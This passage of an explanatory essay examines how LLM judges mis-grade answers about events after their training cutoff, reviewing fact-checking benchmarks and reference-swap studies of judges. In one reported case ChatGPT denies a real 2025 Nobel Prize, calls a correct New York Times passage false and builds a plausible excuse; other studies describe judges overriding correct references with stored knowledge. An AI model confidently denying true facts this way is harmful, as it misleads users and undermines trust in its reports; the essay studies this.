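The Tow Center disagreed, arguing that ChatGPT would have kept giving the outdated answer if the cutoff were the real constraint. But when its staff asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the error came from inconsistent decisions about when to search. Perplexity's explanation also concerned how its system had handled the query. A spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and spent less computing power on it.

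Just a couple of hours after Wired's test, Marcus found that ChatGPT had the story right, and he inferred that OpenAI had patched the problem. He offers no evidence of a patch, and a successful search would have had the same effect. He also notes that Claude and Google's chatbot had answered Wired correctly, so an old cutoff didn't make the wrong answer inevitable.

The Tow Center is right about the product. A company that advertises up-to-date answers should make sure its chatbot searches when someone asks about the news. But the missing search explains only why ChatGPT had no information about the capture. It doesn't explain why ChatGPT denied the capture instead of saying that its information ended in September 2024. The denial is the part that matters for a closed-book judge, because such a judge will lack information about every recent event it grades.

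### Unfamiliar details as signs of fabrication

Evaluators sometimes write instructions that encourage a judge to treat what it does not know as false. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study of ways to detect made-up answers, includes the prompt for a "blind judge". The prompt tells GPT-4.1 that it has no reference material and must use only its own knowledge and reasoning. It then lists five signs of hallucination, or made-up content, starting with "Suspiciously specific details (e.g. invented names, dates, statistics)". The judge returns a probability that the answer contains hallucinated information.

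The prompt asks the judge to look for invented details, but a judge relying only on stored knowledge can't tell an invented name from one that became public after its cutoff. "Google introduced Gemini 4 Hydrogen on November 12, 2026" can look invented because it contains an unfamiliar name and an exact date. Most correct answers about recent news would too, since news largely consists of names, dates and numbers. The instruction also makes a vague answer safer than a precise one, even when the precise one is right.

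Specific details are useful evidence that an answer is made up only if made-up answers contain more of them than correct answers do, and that may not be true. Pawar and colleagues describe a finance question whose correct answer is December 15, 2022. A model answered December 15, 2021, which is wrong but just as specific.

Researchers do give judges this instruction, but the prompt doesn't show how much harm the instruction does. Pawar and colleagues didn't compare verdicts with and without it, and three of their four judging prompts supply an expected answer or a source text. An evaluator could measure the effect fairly easily by deleting the instruction and regrading the same answers about events after the cutoff.

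Small differences in a prompt's wording may change a judge's verdict. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses separate prompts for two kinds of error. Under the prompt for factual contradiction, a claim counts as an error only if there is reliable evidence that it is false, not if it is "merely unsupported" or hard to verify. The prompt for fabrication covers invented or nonexistent entities and events that an answer presents as fact "without a reliable basis in real-world knowledge". A judge with an old cutoff could correctly clear the Gemini 4 Hydrogen answer under the contradiction prompt and then flag it under the fabrication prompt, because the name has no basis in the judge's own knowledge.

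### When the judge has an older answer

When a fact has changed, the judge may lack a record of the new answer and also have an old one that conflicts with it. If its stored knowledge names B as a football team's coach, that is a reason to reject "C". The reason is weaker the more often the fact changes and the longer ago the training data ended.

Suppose coaches leave at a constant rate and stay for three years on average. The chance that the coach at the cutoff still has the job t years later is then e^(−t/3), which is 72% after one year, 51% after two and 26% after four. A judge with a 2022 cutoff should therefore give B only a 26% chance of still being the coach in 2026, even though its training data doesn't mention C. If the judge assumes that it is still 2022, t is zero and the chance is 100%. An older answer is much more misleading when the judge also has the date wrong. For facts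 that rarely change, such as a country's capital, the older answer is likely to stay correct for decades.

An AI model can use a related older fact to justify rejecting a true newer one. In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, Brian Earp (2026) describes asking ChatGPT 5.2 on January 6, 2026, why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had received the prize, which she won in 2025. ChatGPT replied that she had not won it. It said that she had won the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize in 2024 and that people often loosely call that a peace prize. Earp then pasted in a New York Times passage that mentioned her Nobel. ChatGPT called the passage "factually wrong", suggested that the newspaper had confused the two prizes and recommended a correction.

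ChatGPT was right about the Sakharov Prize and its year. Winning that prize didn't rule out a Nobel a year later, so the Nobel was a new event, not a changed fact. But the earlier prize let ChatGPT plausibly explain how both Earp and the New York Times could be mistaken, which made its denial more convincing than if it had only said it had no record of a Nobel. Earp himself began to wonder whether the newspaper was wrong.

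One conversation isn't enough to tell whether the Sakharov Prize caused the model to deny the new prize or whether the model only used it as an excuse. Asking the same model about other 2025 laureates, some with a similar earlier prize and some without, would help to tell. If the earlier prize matters, the model should deny the new one more often for the laureates who had a similar prize before.

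## How often outdated knowledge changes verdicts

How many facts a judge has out of date depends on how fast they change. As in the example of the football coaches, suppose that a kind of fact changes at a constant rate. The chance that it has changed t years after the cutoff is then

1 − exp(−t/T),

where T is the average time that a value lasts. For an office that people hold for four years on average and a judge 18 months past its cutoff, this gives 1 − exp(−1.5/4), or about 31%. The judge would have the wrong name stored for nearly one in three such offices.

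| Average lifetime of a value | 6 months after the cutoff | 18 months | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 39% | 78% | 95% |
| 4 years | 12% | 31% | 53% |
| 20 years | 2% | 7% | 14% |

The rate is usually not exactly constant, because many offices have fixed terms. If everyone served exactly four years and the terms began on evenly spread dates, 37.5% of the offices would have changed hands after 18 months. The choice of cutoff affects the result more. In early December 2026, the formula gives 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash with its official cutoff of March 2026, but 37% in the domains where its knowledge may end in January 2025.

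How many verdicts this affects depends on the mix of questions. In an invented example, a benchmark has 1,000 questions: 900 about things that never change, 80 about who holds an office, and 20 about events since the judge's cutoff. Eighteen months after the cutoff, about 25 of the offices have new holders. Outdated knowledge can affect the verdicts on these and the 20 recent events, which is at most 45 verdicts, or 4.5%. If the judge gets half of those wrong, outdated knowledge causes errors in a little over 2% of all verdicts. The same judge would be wrong half the time if every question were about last month's news. An error rate for AI judges would therefore mean little without a description of the questions.

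The formula also can't supply the "half" in this example, so researchers have to measure how often a judge goes wrong when it lacks the current fact. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* suggests that this rate can be high for changed facts. It tested models on 363 multiple-choice questions about COVID-19 treatment advice that changed between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of an American guideline. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, which have later cutoffs, all scored above 90%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, which have earlier cutoffs, did much worse. But the older models are also weaker in general, and the test had all the models answer questions rather than grade answers.

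### Two fact-checking studies that seem to disagree

In fact-checking experiments, a model calls a claim true or false, which is closer to what a closed-book judge does with a question and a candidate answer.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *RealFactBench*, put about 6,000 claims to seven models. They told each model to act as a professional fact-checking assistant and to reply "unknown" only if no evidence was available. They then compared claims from before 2024 with claims from 2025:

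| Model | Macro-F1, before 2024 | Macro-F1, 2025 | "Unknown", before 2024 | "Unknown", 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.07% | 48.74% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.92% | 45.40% | 8.3% | 29.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.80% | 54.23% | 8.3% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.91% | 64.36% | 5.6% | 9.0% |

GPT-4o's two scores are macro-F1 scores, although the text of the paper calls them "accuracy". An F1 score combines the share of claims a model calls true that are true with the share of true claims it finds. Macro-F1 averages this score with the same score for false claims. The researchers also report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for guessing. GPT-4o's MCC fell from 0.405 to −0.022 on the 2025 claims, which is no better than guessing.

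The cutoff probably didn't cause the whole drop, because the two groups seem to contain different kinds of claims. RealFactBench has three tasks: validating general knowledge, detecting rumors and verifying events. GPT-4o's overall MCC (0.292) is higher than its MCC on any one of them (0.190, 0.167 and −0.001). This happens when the tasks differ in their share of true claims and the model labels claims "true" more often where more of them are true. The older group probably contains most of the general-knowledge claims, many of which come from existing question sets such as SelfAware, and the 2025 group is probably mostly rumors and events. GPT-4o's results on the 2025 claims nearly match its results on event verification, where it scored 49.01% and answered "unknown" 32.2% of the time.

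The differences between models are better evidence, because every model was tested on the same claims. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 8.6 points and GPT-4o lost 21.3. Yang and colleagues credit Claude's strong results partly to its recent release, though it was also the best model on the older claims.

The researchers also gave two models web search. GPT-4o's overall macro-F1 rose from 64.5% to 83.8%, and its "unknown" rate fell from 17.2% to 3.1%. The macro-F1 of Moonshot-V1, a Chinese model, rose from 63.5% to 87.0%. But to save money, the researchers reran only the claims each model had first misjudged, so search could not turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. Random guessing would have corrected about half of those claims. With search, GPT-4o corrected 52.6% and Moonshot-V1 corrected 60.1%. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from search.

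Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) found the opposite trend in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*. They gave five models 61,514 claims in 30 languages, dated from 2007 to 2024, and let them answer "true", "false" or "no verdict". GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 72.57% on claims from before its cutoff to 80.45% on later ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 66.05% to 79.75% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 63.33% to 68.55%, while Llama 3.1 70B's stayed at around 55%.

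GPT-4o declined to give a verdict on 43% of the claims, which many judges can't do. Its accuracy figure covers only the remaining claims.

### Claims that are new in date only

Saju and colleagues point out that a claim made after a model's cutoff can be about something that happened before the cutoff. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* They collected 901 English claims that fact-checkers had reviewed in the last three months of 2025. They asked each of six models to write a fact-checking article about each claim from memory, then compared the evidence in that article with the evidence in the human fact-checker's. If the two were similar enough on three measures, they counted the claim as one that the model could check without new information.

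By this test, between 17.1% (GPT-5.2) and 29.3% (Qwen3.5-122B) of the claims were new in date only. One, published in November 2025, was that Ronald Reagan had signed a law on emergency medical care in 1986. Another was that an English town had canceled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, which happened in 2022. A third was that Barron Trump had announced a 2028 Senate run. That rumor was new, but a model could reject it because he was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30.

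The percentages are approximate because two of the three similarity measures agreed with human reviewers on only 76% and 82% of a sample, and because Qwen3.5-122B's cutoff is unknown, so its training data may include some of the "new" events. But outdated knowledge clearly affects scores. When He and colleagues let the models search the web, all six were 5 to 11 percentage points more accurate on the claims they could check from memory.

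Late claims about older events could explain why accuracy didn't fall in the study by Saju and colleagues, but they can't easily explain why it rose. If a quarter of the late claims are of this kind, that quarter should be about as hard as the older claims, which would pull average accuracy back toward the earlier level but not above it.

Saju and colleagues also checked this directly with 3,033 newer claims, dated from August 2024 to February 2025. They had GPT-4o pick out the claims about specific events after each model's cutoff. When GPT-4o gave a verdict on these, its accuracy was 83.5%, against 81.7% on the other claims. But it gave a verdict on only 917 of the 1,970, so it correctly classified about 39% of them. GPT-4o may also have picked out some older events by mistake, because it had to recognize events that its training data didn't cover.

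### When most of the claims are false

The rise more likely occurs because fact-checkers mostly review false claims. Neither study gives the share of true claims in its data. Yang and colleagues say only that the labels are imbalanced. Saju and colleagues counted "mostly false" and "partly false/misleading" claims as false, which makes the false group larger.

Similar collections are heavily skewed. Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, found that 90% of 60,000 English claims were false under a similar grouping. He and colleagues ended up with 154 claims that none of their models could check from memory, of which 68% were false and 12% true. (The evidence didn't settle the rest.)

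If 90% of the claims in a set are false, a model that rejects every claim has an accuracy of 90% but a macro-F1 of only 47%, because its F1 is about 95% on false claims and zero on true ones. GPT-4o's macro-F1 of 48.74% on RealFactBench's 2025 claims is close to that. The two studies may therefore have seen much the same behavior, which gets a high accuracy but a low macro-F1.

Accuracy can even rise while a model gets much worse at recognizing true claims. Suppose a model accepts 60% of true claims and rejects 70% of false ones before its cutoff, and 60% of the claims are false. After the cutoff it accepts only 20% of true claims and rejects 88% of false ones, and 90% of the claims are false. (These numbers are also invented.) Its accuracy is

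- before the cutoff: 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 66%
- after the cutoff: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.88 = 81%

Saju and colleagues took their data from two sources, so the share of false claims may well have changed over time. The claims up to 2020 came mainly from an existing dataset, X-Fact, and the later ones came from a feed of published fact-checks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model whose accuracy rose the most, has a cutoff of September 2021, so all its post-cutoff claims came from the feed.

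Models can also spot some false claims by how they sound. *Debate-to-Detect (2025)* gave GPT-4o 596 Chinese news items from January to April 2025 (342 real and 254 fake). Without search, GPT-4o classified 74.5% correctly, while calling every item real would have scored 57%. The items were too recent to be in its training data, so it must have relied largely on style, plausibility and older background knowledge.

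A judge grading short factual answers gets less help of this kind. A rumor may be sensational, but "Gemini 4 Hydrogen" sounds as plausible as the name of an older Gemini model. In a related finding, Saju and colleagues report that GPT-4o correctly judged 79% of claims expressed as opinions but only 65% of those stated as facts. Most candidate answers on a factual benchmark are stated as facts.

### A test with equal numbers of true and false claims

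*VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) avoids skewed labels. Its benchmark adds 1,000 fact-checked claims every quarter, half of them "intact" (accurate and not misleading) and half "compromised". Only about 0.3% of published fact-checks concern intact claims, so the researchers had language models write corrected versions of false ones.

Models rate each claim from −1 (compromised) to 1 (intact), and the benchmark reports the mean squared error. A model that always answers 0 ("not enough information") gets an error of about 1. Rating an intact claim as fully compromised gives a squared error of 4 on that claim.

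In a sample of 100 claims from each quarter since 2020, every model's error rose after its cutoff when it worked without search. The average error rose from roughly 0.6 to above 0.8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7. The rise also appeared in claims without images or video. Since each quarter had equal numbers of intact and compromised claims, a growing share of false claims can't explain the rise. This is better evidence that models are worse at checking claims from after their cutoff than either of the 2025 studies provides.

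The researchers also report separate errors for intact and compromised claims from the first quarter of 2026, which fell after every tested model's cutoff:

| Model, without search | Error on intact claims | Error on compromised claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.06 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.18 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.21 | 0.05 |
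| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.27 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 1.40 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 1.42 | 0.25 |

Every model did worse on intact claims than on compromised ones, and all except Claude Opus 4.6 would have done better on intact claims by always answering "not enough information". Gemini 3.1 Pro's error of 1.21 on intact claims is roughly what a model would get by rating 30% of them as completely false and the rest perfectly. The equivalent figure for compromised claims is about 1%.

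Claude Opus 4.6 did best partly because it hedged. When the researchers reduced the ratings to three categories (intact, compromised or not enough information), Claude got 62% right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 81%.

These results suggest that recent models tend to reject true claims about recent events, but they are imperfect evidence about judges. Up to 80% of the claims come with images or video, so some errors concern pictures. The corrected claims might also sound unnatural, but this doesn't seem to explain the result, because in a separate check GPT-5.2's error was higher on intact claims that real people had made (0.58) than on corrected ones (0.46). Its error on compromised claims was 0.19.

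That check also shows that GPT-5.2 leaned toward rejection in a sample not limited to early 2026, so some of the lean may come from the task rather than the cutoff. Gemini 3 Pro had no such lean in that check (0.26 and 0.27 on the two kinds of intact claims, 0.35 on compromised ones), which makes Gemini 3.1 Pro's very lopsided errors on the 2026 claims more suspicious. The researchers could find out how much the cutoff contributes by reporting errors on intact and compromised claims separately for the periods before and after each model's cutoff.

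Fontana and colleagues compared true and false claims over time, using small and medium-sized open models. For claims from 2024, F1 scores fell on true claims and rose on false ones. A change in the sample could produce this whole pattern even if the models were no more likely to reject claims. The sample had 25 true and 25 false claims for each year from 2013 to 2023, then 30 true and 470 false ones for 2024. A model that accepts 70% of true claims and 20% of false ones in every year would get an F1 score on true claims of 0.74 in the balanced years and 0.29 in 2024. Its F1 score on false claims would rise from 0.76 to 0.88.

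### Judges are often too generous

Studies of judges that grade model answers suggest that they tend to be too lenient rather than too strict. *SLMJury (2026)* reports that its three best small judges made 60–65% of their errors by accepting a wrong answer. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information (2025)* tested 12 judges and found that they gave generous ratings when they had no reference answer, because most answers look good on their own.

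*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers when they had no reference answer. Adding one changed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, generally bringing the judges closer to human graders. The abstract gives no separate result for recent facts, so it is unclear whether judges are equally generous about events missing from their training data.

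*A Revisit of Fake News Dataset with Augmented Fact-checking by ChatGPT (2023)* compared ChatGPT's ratings of news statements with those of journalists. For statements made after June 2021, which the study gives as the end of ChatGPT's training data, the journalists rated 72% as false or worse, while ChatGPT rated 53% as true or mostly true. This suggests that ChatGPT accepted many false statements, but the model is now several generations old.

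The task may explain part of the difference. People rarely ask fact-checkers about ordinary true claims, so a model acting as a fact-checker has good reason to treat a claim as suspect. A strong model's answers are usually correct, and a judge grading them should be readier to accept an unfamiliar statement. The false rejection rates implied by VERITAS may therefore be too high for judges in ordinary use, while the general studies of generous judges may understate how often judges reject unfamiliar names and events.

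### The missing measurement

No published study seems to report how often a closed-book judge from 2025 or 2026 rejects correct answers about events after its cutoff. The fact-checking studies test claims instead of answers to questions, and studies of judges often supply a reference answer, as *Judging Against the Reference* does.

The effect wouldn't be hard to measure, because LLMLagBench already has suitable news questions. A researcher could show a closed-book judge each question twice, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong answer of the same kind, such as a different date of death. Comparing the judge's verdicts on questions from before and after its cutoff would show how much the false rejection and false acceptance rates change. Facts that have changed need their own questions, with the older value as the wrong answer.

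About 250 correct answers about events after the judge's training cutoff would be enough to measure a false rejection rate of 20% to within five percentage points. LLMLagBench has seven questions for each week of news, so 250 questions would cover roughly eight months. Its questions end in 2025, which is recent enough to test Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge. Testing the leading models of late 2026 would require new questions, and their cutoffs are so recent that a researcher would have to write more than seven for each week of news.

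## When the judge is given the correct answer and still disagrees

In principle, a reference answer prevents staleness errors, because the judge only has to compare it with the candidate answer. References make judges much more accurate. In *DAFE* (also titled *CLEV*), Badshah and Sajjad (2025) had language models grade the same answers with and without references. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, human graders marked 54% of GPT-3.5's answers correct. Llama 3.1 70B marked 53% correct with references and 85% without them.

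But judges sometimes overrule the reference. One question in the same study was which German foreign minister signed the Treaty of Versailles. The reference and the candidate answer were both Hermann Müller, yet Mistral 7B marked the answer wrong, with the explanation that Müller was the chancellor and Gustav Stresemann had signed. (When Mistral 7B answered the question itself, it gave a third name, Matthias Erzberger.) The treaty dates from 1919, so outdated knowledge doesn't explain this error. But a judge that overrules a correct reference about 1919 could presumably do the same with one about last month, when its knowledge is more likely to be out of date.

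### Swapping the reference answer

Dongryeol Lee and colleagues measured how often judges do this in *Judging Against the Reference*. They took 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (a version of Natural Questions), PopQA and the science question set SciQ. They added 452 from the August 18, 2025 edition of FreshQA, which includes many questions about changing facts. For each question they made up a second, false reference, and they had GPT-4o write one candidate answer to fit each reference. This gives four pairings. For "How many UC schools are there in the United States?", where UC is the University of California, they are:

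| Reference | Candidate answer | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (original) | 10 | Correct |
| 10 (original) | 126 | Incorrect |
| 126 (swapped) | 10 | Incorrect |
| 126 (swapped) | 126 | Correct |

The judge's job is to grade against the reference, so it should accept "126" when the reference is 126, however odd that looks.

The researchers made the false references in two main ways. A *random swap* takes an answer of the same type (a person, a number, a date) from another question in the set. This can produce nonsense, such as naming the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. A *plausible swap* uses a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, such as another goalkeeper for a question about a goalkeeper. The researchers kept a plausible swap only if none of the judges judged it correct.

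They then compared each judge's accuracy under the two references. Accuracy under one reference is the share of right verdicts over both candidate answers, and the *reference-polarity accuracy gap* is

RPAG = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references.

A judge that only compares the answer with the reference scores the same with original and swapped references, so its gap is zero. A judge that ignores the reference and grades perfectly from its own knowledge scores 100% with the original references and 0% with the swapped ones, a gap of 100 points. A judge that rejects every answer whenever the reference looks wrong to it scores 50% with swapped references, because half of those rejections are correct.

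### What the thirteen judges did

These are the results for FreshQA. The two middle columns break down the accuracy under random swaps.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, random swap | Accepts the answer matching the swapped reference | Rejects the original answer | Gap with plausible swaps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 64.3% | 34.6% | 94.0% | 8.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 73.4% | 53.2% | 93.6% | 4.4 |
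| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.1% | 98.5% | 91.8% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.8% | 67.4% | 58.8% | 76.1% | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.3% | 73.4% | 51.0% | 95.8% | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.5% | 70.3% | 57.2% | 83.4% | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97.8% | 74.5% | 50.6% | 98.5% | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 96.2% | 72.2% | 58.8% | 85.6% | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.4% | 77.2% | 78.7% | 75.6% | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.9% | 75.7% | 53.9% | 97.6% | 1.3 |
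| Qwen3 30B | 98.1% | 69.7% | 50.8% | 88.7% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, thinking | 97.3% | 86.8% | 96.5% | 77.2% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking | 97.7% | 93.9% | 97.8% | 88.9% | −0.1 |

With random swaps, GPT-4o falls from 97.1% to 64.3%, while GPT-5 falls only from 97.6% to 95.1%. The ten judges without a built-in thinking mode lose 16 to 33 points.

Lee and colleagues conclude that judges rely too much on their stored knowledge. The breakdown suggests, more specifically, that GPT-4o accepts an answer only if the answer matches the reference and also looks true. When the reference is false, hardly any answer meets both conditions. If GPT-4o were grading only from its own knowledge, it would accept the original answer, but it rejects that answer 94% of the time.

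The thinking judges and GPT-5 make the opposite mistake of accepting too much. They nearly always accept the answer that matches the reference, and most of their remaining errors come from also accepting the original answer, as if matching either the reference or their own knowledge were enough.

If the swapped reference were a real update, GPT-4o's mistake would be rejecting the current answer, and GPT-5's would be accepting the outdated one. GPT-4o's mistake would harm a leaderboard far more. At these rates, better models would still score higher, but each extra point of true accuracy would raise a model's score by only 0.29 points with GPT-4o as the judge (0.346 + 0.940 − 1), compared with 0.90 with GPT-5.

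Larger judges weren't reliably better. On NQ-Open with random swaps, the gap was 23.7 points for Qwen2.5 7B, 30.4 for the 32B and 24.2 for the 72B. A bigger model may follow instructions better, but it also stores more facts that can conflict with the reference.

The gap depended more on the subject of the questions than on the size of the judge. For most judges it was widest on SciQ, where GPT-4o lost 48.7 points with random swaps, and usually narrowest on PopQA. The researchers point out that PopQA consists largely of "who" questions, which still make sense with another name as the answer, whereas SciQ covers settled science that the judges know well.

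The fame of the person named in the answer also matters. In a separate test, the researchers replaced people's names with very well-known or very obscure ones. For example, they changed the answer to "Who played the Elephant Man in the film?" from John Hurt to Dwayne Johnson. Every judge had a wider gap with the famous names, probably because a judge knows enough about Dwayne Johnson to be sure he wasn't in the film, but can't rule out an actor it has never heard of. A newly appointed official whom the judge doesn't know should therefore cause less trouble than a television comedian who has just become president.

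### Instructions and reasoning

The researchers tried to fix the problem by changing GPT-4o's prompt. Each cell below gives the accuracy gap in points, first with random swaps and then with plausible ones.

| Question set | Standard prompt | Explicit instruction to use only the reference | Worked examples with swapped references | Chain of thought | Chain of thought, majority of several samples |
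|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 37.3 / 13.0 | 22.5 / 11.2 | 33.3 / 15.6 | 40.3 / 8.1 | 42.7 / 7.1 |
| SciQ | 48.7 / 22.0 | 34.1 / 20.2 | 49.2 / 26.6 | 66.2 / 17.8 | 65.4 / 11.8 |
| PopQA | 27.1 / 10.9 | 18.5 / 10.4 | 25.9 / 12.4 | 15.7 / 2.3 | 16.7 / 2.0 |
| FreshQA | 32.8 / 8.4 | 21.5 / 7.4 | 28.4 / 9.2 | 35.0 / 2.1 | 39.6 / 1.9 |

The explicit instruction warns the judge that the reference may differ from its own knowledge and forbids it to override the reference. This narrows every gap, by about a third for random swaps, but GPT-4o still loses 21.5 points on FreshQA. The worked examples, which pair swapped references with the right verdicts, barely help, and with plausible swaps they slightly widen the gap.

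Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the judge for up to five bullet points of reasoning before its verdict, narrows the gap for plausible swaps on all four question sets. On FreshQA, the gap drops from 8.4 points to 2.1. For random swaps, the prompting widens the gap on three sets and narrows it only on PopQA.

On SciQ, the gap of 66.2 points means that GPT-4o scored at most 33.8% with swapped references, lower than it would have scored by rejecting every answer. It must therefore often have accepted the original answer, even though that answer contradicted the reference. When GPT-4o had room to reason, it relied more on its own knowledge to grade.

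Lee and colleagues read the reasoning in 50 cases where chain of thought had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the judge explicitly overrode the reference with its stored knowledge. In the *Jungle Book* example, it wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the candidate answer repeated the mistake and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then marked the candidate wrong. Because the sample includes only failures, it shows how they happen but not how common they are.

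Built-in thinking helps much more than chain of thought. On FreshQA with random swaps, the gap is 28.4 points for the ordinary Qwen3 30B and 3.8 for the thinking version. For the 4B models, the gaps are 23.2 and 10.5 points. On SciQ, however, the 4B thinking model still loses 40.0 points, only slightly less than the ordinary model's 44.3. The thinking model accepts 93% of the answers that match the swapped reference, but also 76% of the original answers.

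The judges in these results were given the correct answer and only had to use it. Reasoning can remind a judge what its task is, which is different from supplying a fact it lacks.

### Fast-changing facts and real updates

The study's most important result for staleness errors is that judges follow the reference more readily when the fact in question changes quickly. FreshQA labels each question as never-changing, slow-changing or fast-changing. Averaged over the judges, the gap was small for fast-changing facts and larger for stable ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that judges hold weaker beliefs about things that keep changing, so the reference overrides those beliefs more easily. If so, judges follow the reference most readily on the questions where their knowledge is likely to be out of date.

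Research on models that answer questions is divided on this. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, found that models store conflicting versions of changing facts and that text in the prompt is less likely to change their answers about those facts. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) notes that another benchmark, MULAN, led to the opposite conclusion. These studies are weaker evidence about judges with references, because those judges don't have to answer the question. Another possible explanation for the FreshQA result is that fast-changing questions more often ask for a name or a number, so a random swap looks less absurd, as it does on PopQA.

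A bigger worry is that all the swapped references are false, whereas a real update is true and usually plausible. With plausible swaps, which are closer to real updates, most judges lose only a point or two on FreshQA. But even a plausible swap may contradict the judge's correct knowledge, such as what Iceland is made of.

The study's figures allow a more direct check on real conflicts, because the researchers also asked every judge to answer the questions itself. GPT-4o's answer disagreed with FreshQA's original reference on 200 of the 452 questions. Many of these disagreements probably come from outdated knowledge, since its training data end in October 2023, nearly two years before this edition of FreshQA. With the original references, GPT-4o rejected a matching answer only about 3% of the time, or on roughly 14 questions. Even if all 14 were among the 200, it would have wrongly rejected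 7% of the correct answers that conflicted with its own. It rejected 20% of matching answers with plausible swaps and 65% with random ones.

GPT-5 did better still, rejecting no matching answers even though it disagreed with 115 of the references. Ten of the thirteen judges rejected at most one matching answer in the whole set. Some disagreements may have been "I don't know" answers or differences in wording, and GPT-4o had written the candidates from the references, which made them easy to match. But the calculation suggests that a correct reference prevents nearly all false rejections, and that the figures for random swaps greatly overstate the danger from real updates.

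A small check in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) supports the same conclusion, but only weakly. The paper reviewed 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which graded against ordinary references, and found one error. The judge had ignored the reference and used its own knowledge to accept an answer to a different reading of an ambiguous question. One error in 30 is compatible with a true error rate as high as 17%.

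False acceptances are harder to rule out. Testing for them requires giving the judge the current answer as the reference and an outdated answer it still believes as the candidate. The instructions given to GPT-5 for writing plausible swaps suggested people who had held the same title at another time, but the researchers discarded any swap that a judge believed, including any outdated answers the test needed.

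The closest experiment used each judge's own wrong answer as the swapped reference. The accuracy gap almost disappeared, so judges were about as accurate when the reference contradicted their answer as when it repeated it. The paper reports this result only for NQ-Open, and a gap near zero doesn't prove that both accuracies were high.

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), a study of conflicts between a model's knowledge and its prompt, summarizes experiments by Kortukov and colleagues with realistic documents. Models corrected their answers more reliably than tests with artificial documents had suggested, but they were more likely to keep their original answer if it appeared anywhere in the prompt. Judges may have the same problem when they grade an outdated answer, because that answer is always in the prompt.

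### An outdated date that passed

Badshah and Sajjad give an example of such a false acceptance. The question was when the New England Patriots last played the Miami Dolphins. The reference answer was November 24, 2024, but the judge accepted the candidate answer of January 1, 2023, explaining that the date "matches the information provided".

The judge's explanation treats two different dates as a match, which looks like a careless comparison. The researchers present this case as a problem with recent information, but nothing in the explanation disputes the reference or mentions older information. Still, an explanation written after a verdict may not reveal its cause. A judge with the 2023 game in its training data might have recognized the answer and stopped checking.

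One way to help separate the two explanations is to have the same judge grade wrong dates for old events, such as a 1998 football match, with the right date as the reference. If it accepted those as often as wrong answers about recent events, outdated knowledge would have little to do with its errors.

Across the study, judges agreed less with people on FreshQA than on HotpotQA. The researchers had five models answer 300 questions from each of five sets, and three graduate students graded the answers. Measured against the majority of the human graders, individual judges' macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.84 on FreshQA and from 0.90 to 0.99 on HotpotQA. The two main judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, disagreed with each other on 28% to 44% of FreshQA answers, depending on which model wrote them, but on at most 13% of HotpotQA answers.

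Outdated knowledge could cause this pattern, but so could errors in the human grades. The students accepted 81.7% of the FreshQA answers by Mistral 7B, a small model that had no search. That is almost as high as the 83.7% they accepted on TriviaQA, which mostly asks about old facts, and about twice the 40.0% on HotpotQA. Only 15.6% of Mistral's FreshQA answers contained the reference answer word for word, though correct answers often use other words. A small model with old training data should struggle on questions about changing facts, so the students may have been too lenient.

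Badshah and Sajjad also write that judges tended to accept wrong answers to time-sensitive questions, but that isn't true of all the judges, at least by the students' standard. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 60.7% of Mistral's FreshQA answers and Llama 3.1 70B accepted 59.0%, both far less than the students accepted, while the three older judges accepted between 84% and 86%. If the students were too lenient, the two stricter judges may have been closer to the truth, and their low agreement scores would be misleading.

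### Does the problem get worse with stronger models?

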